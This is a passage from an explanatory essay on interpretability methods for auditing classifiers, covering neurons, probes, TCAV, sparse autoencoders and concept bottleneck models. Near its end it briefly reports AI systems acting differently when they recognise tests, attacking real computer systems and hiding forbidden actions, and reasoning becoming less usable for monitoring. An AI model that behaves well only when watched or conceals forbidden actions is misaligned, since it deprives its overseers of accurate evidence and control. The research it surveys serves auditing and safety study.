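Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect patterns related to its original one, then patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

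*Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, introduced the idea in a subsection, but he had not then watched neurons develop during training. He later retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that they were spreading into neighbouring territory.

Anyone could make up a chain of associations afterwards to connect nearly any two triggers, so it is important to watch the order in which a neuron acquires them. The chain is evidence only if the neuron acquired its triggers in the order the chain describes. Gao illustrates such a chain with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

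Under superposition, an auditor who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. If recursive generalization is right, the others should be closely related to it, so an auditor who finds that a neuron in a skin classifier responds to irregular borders would know to try hairs, shadows and pen marks next.

Related meanings in one neuron can do as much harm as unrelated ones. In the invented skin classifier, h1 might well have responded first to ragged dark edges and later also to the ragged dark lines of a surgeon's pen. That extension would make sense, but h1 would still add 3 to the score of a harmless mole with ink beside it. An auditor who labelled h1 "ragged dark line" would have a true description and a useful warning, but still couldn't tell the two cues apart.

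### Counting jobs in a language model

Neurons in recent language models differ slightly from those in InceptionV1. Each one multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's inputs, a gate g and a second sum u:

a = σ(g) × u

The function σ is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is on, and u can make its value positive or negative. The two signs may have different triggers, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole".

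From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He warns that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen, especially the minimum activation that counts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Counting weak activations therefore increases the number of concepts assigned to a neuron, though the concepts are usually related. Tools can also report concepts that a neuron doesn't represent. One tool assigned unrelated concepts to the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding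 text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

For strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He added an overall number mainly because early reviewers wanted one.

In 2023 his own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two estimates, and nobody has measured how much each change contributed, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't show that networks have become that much more readable.

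### What the strong activations explain

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero every time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations have little effect, which partly answers Bricken and colleagues' warning against judging neurons by their strongest activations.

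The answer is only partial because 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, while an auditor cares about individual decisions near a threshold. Suppose a mole's uneven colour sets h2 in the invented skin classifier to 1.9, and a faint trace of ink sets h1 to 0.1. The score is 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 1.9 − 2 = +0.05, so the classifier flags the mole. If h1 were 0, the score would be −0.1 and the classifier would not flag it.

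The researchers traced which earlier components caused each neuron to fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach might well split h1, since its signals for ink and ragged edges could come from different detectors. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

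Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the second, the model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these values for an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the third, a model guided by the descriptions could write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

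The third result is impressive because a vague description would do little to help beat such a large collection. The 95% figure is easier to overrate because random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject, so the test would not show whether a description of the Colorado neuron separates Colorado from Utah. The figure is also less useful in practice because firings are rare. If a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100, and the predictor is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, then among 10,000 passages the predictor will correctly predict 95 firings and wrongly predict 495. Only about one in six of its predicted firings will be real.

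### A smaller share but a larger number

All the sparsity figures in that paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to stay within that limit.

Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models (models without separate experts).

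| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

An auditor who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 79 hours for a single token. By these figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, each with two poles. Cammarata estimates that he doesn't understand 2 to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B. If the same share held for the Gemma model, between 53,000 and 107,000 poles would be unexplained.

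The study also gives reason to doubt that Goodfire's model is typical. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original calculation. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Expert neurons may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. A classifier without a router wouldn't have its tokens sorted this way.

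The study counted how many neurons matter but did not try to name them, so these results don't show that the neurons are unreadable. A planned second part is meant to test the 90% claim.

### Neurons against dictionaries

The number is much smaller if an auditor wants to explain one behaviour and not everything the model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a language model choose a verb to match its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept a chosen set of neurons working, fixed all the others at their average values, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

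faithfulness = (m_set − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the preference for the right verb over the wrong one. It is m_full in the intact model, m_set when only the chosen neurons work, and m_none when every neuron is at its average. If these were 4.0, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness would be 95%. The researchers also ran the opposite test. They held the chosen neurons fixed and let the others work, which should make the preference mostly disappear.

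About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit made of sparse-autoencoder latents needs about the same number.

Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured latents over neurons. Researchers had often compared latents with a layer's outputs, in which another set of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own values made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and latents.

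A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since 200 neurons could control a verb without any of them having a clear meaning. The paper's second case offers some evidence of readability. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires working out the state first. The researchers found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them.

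Some dictionary entries may also largely duplicate single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. In late layers, entries that closely match a single neuron typically account for about half or more of the activity. In transcoders for the Gemma family, their share of that activity rises from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. These entries also tend to reappear after retraining from a different random start, while the others vary more.

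This supports Cammarata's view for strong activations in late layers. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found few matching entries in early layers, and when they sampled the whole range of a neuron's activity, neurons were harder to interpret than transcoder entries.

Neurons were also poor at isolating specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder entry and the neurons that best detected it. The neurons scored an average of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But in the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder entry was responding to the right phrase 75.6% of the time and the neurons almost never. An auditor looking for a phrase such as "women's college" in a hiring model could therefore find neurons that detect it with an excellent score but mainly respond to something else.

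### What a neuron adds

Most attempts to interpret a neuron start with what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, also looked at what it contributes. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its value and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. The list is the same whichever trigger fires the neuron, so a neuron with several triggers may still contribute one thing.

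One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple. An automated description of the triggers doesn't mention "John".

The same approach helped with two other objections to neurons. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The researchers usually had to alter many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to that fact.

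Judging a neuron by its output does little for the last layer of a classifier. A last-layer neuron in a two-way classifier contributes a single number to a single score. By this standard, h1 in the skin classifier is clean because it always adds evidence for cancer, but an auditor already knows that from its weight. The auditor wants to know whether a border or a pen mark triggered it. The Anthropic study is more useful for earlier layers, where a neuron might contribute something more specific, such as "ragged edge".

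### How much readable neurons would explain

Several researchers objected to the essay soon after it appeared, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

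Potts's complaint was stronger in October than it is now, because the companion paper and the Anthropic study have since added experiments. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. Someone could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata partly agrees, saying that some people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

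Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Another part, attention, moves information between words, and all the parts write to the running total. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the neuron layers as fairly tractable already but expects attention and the running total to need different tools. Outsiders can't check the most advanced commercial models at all. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody knows whether the techniques work on the ones with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the techniques to carry over.

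Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the essay interesting but doesn't think it changes the picture much. The International Business Times reports that he also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. His team had changed direction the year before, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether their methods helped (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). By that standard, the early results for neurons are mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026).

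## The view that audits should rest on tests, not on names for units

The classifiers that beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons had the advantage of training on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Some researchers think most audits should also use labelled examples. An auditor usually has particular questions, such as whether a skin classifier reacts to ink or whether a hiring model marks women down. Labelled examples can answer many of these questions even if no unit in the network has a single meaning.

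The most direct test is to change the property and compare the classifier's outputs, for example by washing the ink off a mole. Some properties, such as a patient's age in a retinal scan, can't be changed this way. Linear probes and a method called TCAV avoid this problem by using the network's activations, and they need only some examples that have the property and some that don't.

### Linear probes

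A linear probe is a small classifier that takes another network's activations as its input. To build one for ink, the auditor labels a set of photographs as inked or not, runs the skin classifier on them, and records the value h_k of every neuron in one layer. The probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Σ v_k h_k + c)))

where p is the estimated probability of ink. Training adjusts the weights v_k and the constant c and leaves the skin classifier alone. It tries to minimise the average loss, which is −ln p for an inked photograph and −ln(1 − p) for one without ink. Giving an inked photograph a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while giving it 0.01 costs 4.6, so training punishes confident mistakes heavily. The auditor then checks the probe on photographs that it hasn't seen.

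A probe can detect a property that has no neuron of its own. In the invented skin classifier with the extra neuron h3, a probe for irregular borders can learn the direction h1 − h3, with a constant of −1. The auditor therefore does not have to decide what h1 means.

Probes also take very little compute to train. A probe on a layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,001 adjustable numbers, while a large sparse autoencoder has billions.

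If every inked lesion in the auditor's collection also has an irregular border, the probe may learn to detect the border instead of the ink, and it will look accurate until it is tested on an inked mole with a smooth border. The collection therefore has to include lesions that have ink or an irregular border, but not both.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the layer contains the information. Neuron h3 is a perfect ink probe, yet its weight in the score is zero. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since the network may encode it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum.

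### Testing whether a concept moves the score

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", goes further by testing whether a concept affects the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affected a network's rating of how much a person in a photograph looked like a doctor.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a linear probe. They train it to tell examples of the concept from random examples, and then keep only its direction, v, scaled to length 1. For each input x, they calculate how fast the score for a class would change if the activations h(x) moved a tiny distance along that direction:

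S(x) = ∇score(h(x)) · v

The symbol ∇score stands for the list of rates at which the score changes with each neuron. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four photographs. The rates differ between photographs because later ReLUs are on for some and off for others.

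| Photograph | Rate for neuron 1 | Rate for neuron 2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph C counts as much as photograph B, although the concept affects B twelve times as much. A TCAV score of 1 therefore means that the concept raises the classifier's score for every photograph, possibly by very little.

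Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This removes directions that give inconsistent results. Passing the test is weak evidence that a concept is important, because with 500 runs that vary by about 0.1, an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The test can also discard a concept that matters, because one that strongly raises the classifier's score for half the inputs and strongly lowers it for the other half has a TCAV score of 0.5.

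The choice of examples can matter even more. In the last layer of the skin classifier, the rates for h1, h2 and h3 are always 1.5, 1.0 and 0. If the auditor's examples include no irregular borders, ink raises h1 and h3 together, so the direction is (0.71, 0, 0.71). S is then about 1.06 for every photograph, and TCAV correctly shows that ink matters.

Suppose a more careful auditor includes irregular borders in both groups. Neuron h3 still separates ink from no ink perfectly, but h1 no longer does. A probe that maximizes the gap between the groups will use h3 alone, so the direction is (0, 0, 1) and S is zero for every photograph. This answer is wrong even though the examples are better, because the direction that best detects ink differs from the direction in which ink moves the activations. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's avoids the problem here, since it gives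 the first direction in both cases.

Results from real networks are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying accuracy, and TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the picture. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network, and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. The people were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

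The researchers then applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, aneurysms scored fairly high, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1. This is close to what an auditor needs, and nobody had to name a neuron to get it, though someone did have to think of testing for aneurysms.

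### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If separated features are more useful than raw activations for building detectors, detectors built from them should work better, at least on unfamiliar data. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to a language model. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. They trained their detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to do better on new jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

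The plain linear probe performed best and was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

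Smith and colleagues also trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and this probe did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks too. So the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information, and no choice of latents could have recovered it. Anyone who audits a model by reading through a dictionary of latents could miss such information.

It was only one task, and members of the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. Harmful intent is also a broad property that may not correspond to any small set of latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. They made the task hard in four ways: few examples, many more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. These problems are common in medicine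 and hiring, where confirmed cases are often rare and past decisions make unreliable labels.

SAE probes won on some of the 113 datasets, but individual wins prove little, because two equally good methods would each win on about half by chance. The researchers instead simulated someone who tries several methods on spare data, picks the best, and applies it to new cases. Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not consistently improve the results.

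*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the paper's results as "substantially more negative" than those in the same group's post from a few months earlier. It also warns that the better reconstructions of newer autoencoders don't necessarily help on tasks people care about.

Together, the two studies give auditors good reason to start with a plain probe when they know what to look for and have labels. However, both studies measure detection in language models. An autoencoder could be a poor detector and still help explain why a classifier made a particular decision.

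### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Based on results like those above, Nanda and colleagues call this a tactical error in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error was worth. They say they learned far more from trying to use the latents.

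Nanda and colleagues now measure success on practical tasks and try the simplest methods first. They say they changed their approach because progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks had been disappointing and the reconstruction error of dictionaries showed no sign of going away. Most existing techniques also struggled with the large models and long chains of reasoning that now concern the team most.

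Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests found no misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, misconduct appeared in about 8% of cases. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

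The example supports simple, labelled methods, but it is a problem for anyone who would rely only on a model's outputs. Even without detecting that it is being audited, a skin classifier can pass a test because the test photographs are cleaner than the ones a clinic takes.

In a comment on the post, one reader objected to the change of direction, arguing that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity and that Darwin could not have said in advance what his theory would be good for. Another reader thought that nearly all progress comes from modest, practical steps. The first argument may be right about science, but an auditor who has to approve or reject a classifier this year can't wait for a discovery.

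Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. That proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

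Lindsey gives more urgent reasons than DeepMind did. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants more tools that inspect activations.

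Both laboratories have given up on complete explanations as their main goal, but both still study the internals of models. Lindsey's argument may apply even more strongly to an ordinary classifier, because the classifier produces a score without any reasoning. An auditor who wants more than a record of inputs and outputs therefore has to examine its internals.

### The cue that nobody labelled

The main objection to this view is that a probe detects only what somebody thought to label. An auditor might build excellent probes for sex, age and skin colour, find nothing wrong with the skin classifier, and never learn that it reacts to ink.

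Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think this explains why autoencoders have looked disappointing. Autoencoders did worse than other methods when researchers gave them a concept to detect or act on, but did well when researchers gave them data and the concepts were the output. Peng and colleagues accept that other methods may be better for the first kind of task. They recommend autoencoders for the second, including the search for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs and for spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes.

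Nanda and colleagues largely agree. They describe sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovery without labels, and cite cases in which researchers used them to extract a model's hidden goal or to find that a model represents which people and things it knows facts about. Once they know what they want to study, they prefer to build a dataset for it.

I would put less weight on this division of labour than Peng and colleagues do, because autoencoders may not be the best tool for discovery either. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to look for spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. An auditor can, for instance, sort thousands of unlabelled photographs by the classifier's score and look at the benign moles near the top. If many of them have pen marks, the auditor can notice this without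 an autoencoder.

Newer tools also compete with autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents that used these descriptions were better than agents without them at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. The method also needs a model that can write, so it can't be used on a network that only scores photographs without adaptation.

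Single neurons may also help with discovery. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the models.

Auditors need to check the suggestions of any tool. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents and the auditor flags each one that is more active in misclassified cases than in others, with a 1% risk of a false alarm per latent. Even if no latent is related to the errors, the auditor will flag about 100. To find out whether "pen marks" is a real lead or a false alarm, the auditor has to go back to labelled tests, using new photographs with and without pen marks.

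### Whether a complete list is possible

Lewis Smith, the first author of the jailbreak comparison, has argued in a personal essay that an auditor's hope of avoiding guesswork by making the dictionary large enough to capture everything depends on a "strong feature hypothesis" that may well be false. The hypothesis is that a large enough catalogue of features, each understandable by itself, would completely describe what a network does. It combines several claims, some of which Smith doubts more than others.

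Smith accepts that networks represent many properties as directions and finds superposition fairly uncontroversial. A linear probe depends only on the first claim, and only for the property it tests.

Some directions may not stand for anything a person can understand in isolation. A computer program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might have directions like this, and nobody could label one correctly by looking at the photographs that activate it. The role of a direction can also depend on where the network uses it. Smith looked at latents in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but many appeared to mean something narrower when judged by the text that activated them most.

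A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six latents describe it correctly. A larger dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Those latents would be more precise, but the auditor would understand less about how the network works.

Smith is most sceptical of the claim that everything a network computes goes through directions that stand for something. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched a huge number of continuations and that move led to better results on average. The program stores a number for each move's value, but the reason one value is higher may not be stored anywhere. Smith calls this "tacit" representation, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for cases where a system behaves as if it had information that it never represents explicitly.

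These arguments show that a complete catalogue could fail, but not how often it would. A network that scores photographs doesn't search through chess positions, and it may well represent most of its important cues explicitly. Smith also thinks looking for features is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour. The objection is to treating a catalogue as a guarantee that nothing worrying remains.

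A hiring model could fail in the same way, even if it did something much simpler than playing chess. Suppose it has ten units, each of which detects an ordinary word that is more common in women's applications, and it subtracts 0.1 from the score for each of these words it finds. If, among equally qualified applicants, women use six of the words on average and men use two, the women will score 0.4 lower on average. No unit represents sex, and each of the ten labels would look harmless by itself, so an auditor could read them all and approve the model. The auditor could find the gap by comparing the average scores of these men and women, without examining the network's units.

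## The view that consequential classifiers should be built from named concepts

The hiring model with ten harmless-looking words was at least short enough to read in full. Few neural classifiers are, and some researchers think nobody should use an unreadable model for a serious decision if a readable one would perform as well. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

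Rudin mainly objects to training a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and calling the imitation an explanation. A perfect imitation would make the original classifier unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the classifier in, for example, 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

Even an imitation that reproduces a model's answers may use inputs that the model doesn't. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, included race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so race can help reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. The scores could still be unfair, as the hiring model was to women. COMPAS also needs more than 130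 answers about each person. If the people entering them mistype 1%, about 73% of the files will contain at least one error.

The argument also counts against sparse autoencoders, because they reconstruct a classifier's activations imperfectly. It is weaker against washing the ink off a mole or ablating a neuron, since those tests use the original classifier.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

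Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable classifiers have to make more mistakes than opaque ones. Most people who accept opaque classifiers do so because they expect fewer mistakes. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, an opaque classifier. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. People can see that these rules treat young men and young women differently, and can argue about whether they should.

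Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models will be almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. This isn't guaranteed, and finding a readable model can take a lot of computation and expert time.

The evidence is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. In a photograph the columns are pixels, and a short rule about the redness of a few pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that "readable" must mean something different for images, and points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The other option is for a network to turn the pixels into meaningful columns first.

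### A classifier with concepts in the middle

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The first part, g, takes in a picture x and predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen beforehand. The second part, f, makes the decision from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build a classifier from named concepts, developers need training pictures that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. They give one layer of an ordinary network as many neurons as there are concepts, and train each neuron to match a different concept.

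There are three ways to train the two parts. In an independent bottleneck, f learns from the experts' concept labels. In a sequential one, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. In a joint one, both learn together by minimising

decision loss + λ × concept loss

where a small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the decisions.

Koh and colleagues built classifiers from named concepts for knee X-rays, which radiologists grade for arthritis, and for photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray model used 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and the bird model used 112, such as wing colour.

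| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the bird images by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The X-rays may be an unusually easy case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, whereas there is no agreed list of concepts that defines a good job applicant.

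The bottlenecks also got fewer concepts wrong (3%) than linear probes fitted afterwards to the standard bird network (9%). This is a reason not to rely on probes alone, since a probe can't recover a concept that the network never learned to represent well.

### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with one of the predicted concepts can replace it and see how the decision changes. Suppose the invented skin classifier now has a bottleneck with three concepts. One is an irregular border. The others are variegated pigmentation (uneven colour) and clustered brown dots, which MIT News gives as examples of concepts a clinician might suggest. Each concept is a probability between 0 and 1:

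score = 3·border + 1.5·colour + 1.5·dots − 2

Someone photographs a benign mole with pen marks beside it, and the first part of the network mistakes the pen marks for an irregular border. It predicts 0.9 for irregular border and 0.1 for each of the other two concepts, so the score is 2.7 + 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 = +1, and the classifier flags the mole. A doctor sees "irregular border: 0.9", looks at the mole, finds a smooth border and changes the value to 0. The score falls to −1.7, and the predicted probability of cancer falls from about 73% to about 15%.

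The doctor didn't need to know about ink to make the correction, but it only helps this patient. The classifier will make the same mistake with the next inked mole. The bottleneck makes f readable but leaves g opaque. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can rely on accidental correlations and still predict the concepts accurately on test data that shares them.

In a simulation with the X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with radiologists' readings lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one joint model with a small λ, replacing the predictions with the true concepts made the decisions slightly worse, because the model's concepts no longer matched the experts' well.

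Bottlenecks can also reduce the use of shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto its own kind of background during training, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the network saw each concept against many backgrounds. A skin classifier would get less of this protection if surgeons mostly inked lesions with irregular borders, because ink would then predict both the concept and the diagnosis.

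### How a named unit gets a second meaning

The concepts usually pass from g to f as probabilities, and a probability contains more information than a yes or no. Suppose the skin classifier predicts 0.1 for "irregular border" on a smooth mole without ink and 0.4 on the same mole with ink. Both values mean "probably not", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the decision changes:

| Smooth mole with uneven colour | Border | Colour | Dots | Score | Score with concepts rounded to 0 or 1 |
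|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ink | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Researchers call this leakage. The border unit now also carries information about ink, so it is polysemantic even though its builders named it after one concept and trained it to match that concept.

Joint training encourages leakage, because information that improves the decision lowers the loss wherever the network puts it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can also happen without joint training. They trained a bottleneck to say whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither the training data nor the test data contained fours or fives, so the right answer for both concepts was always "no". Knowing the true concepts would allow only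 a guess, with 50% accuracy. The bottleneck reached 69%, even though its first part had learned the concepts before the second part was trained to make the decision. The predicted probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit, and this variation helped the second part tell odd digits from even ones.

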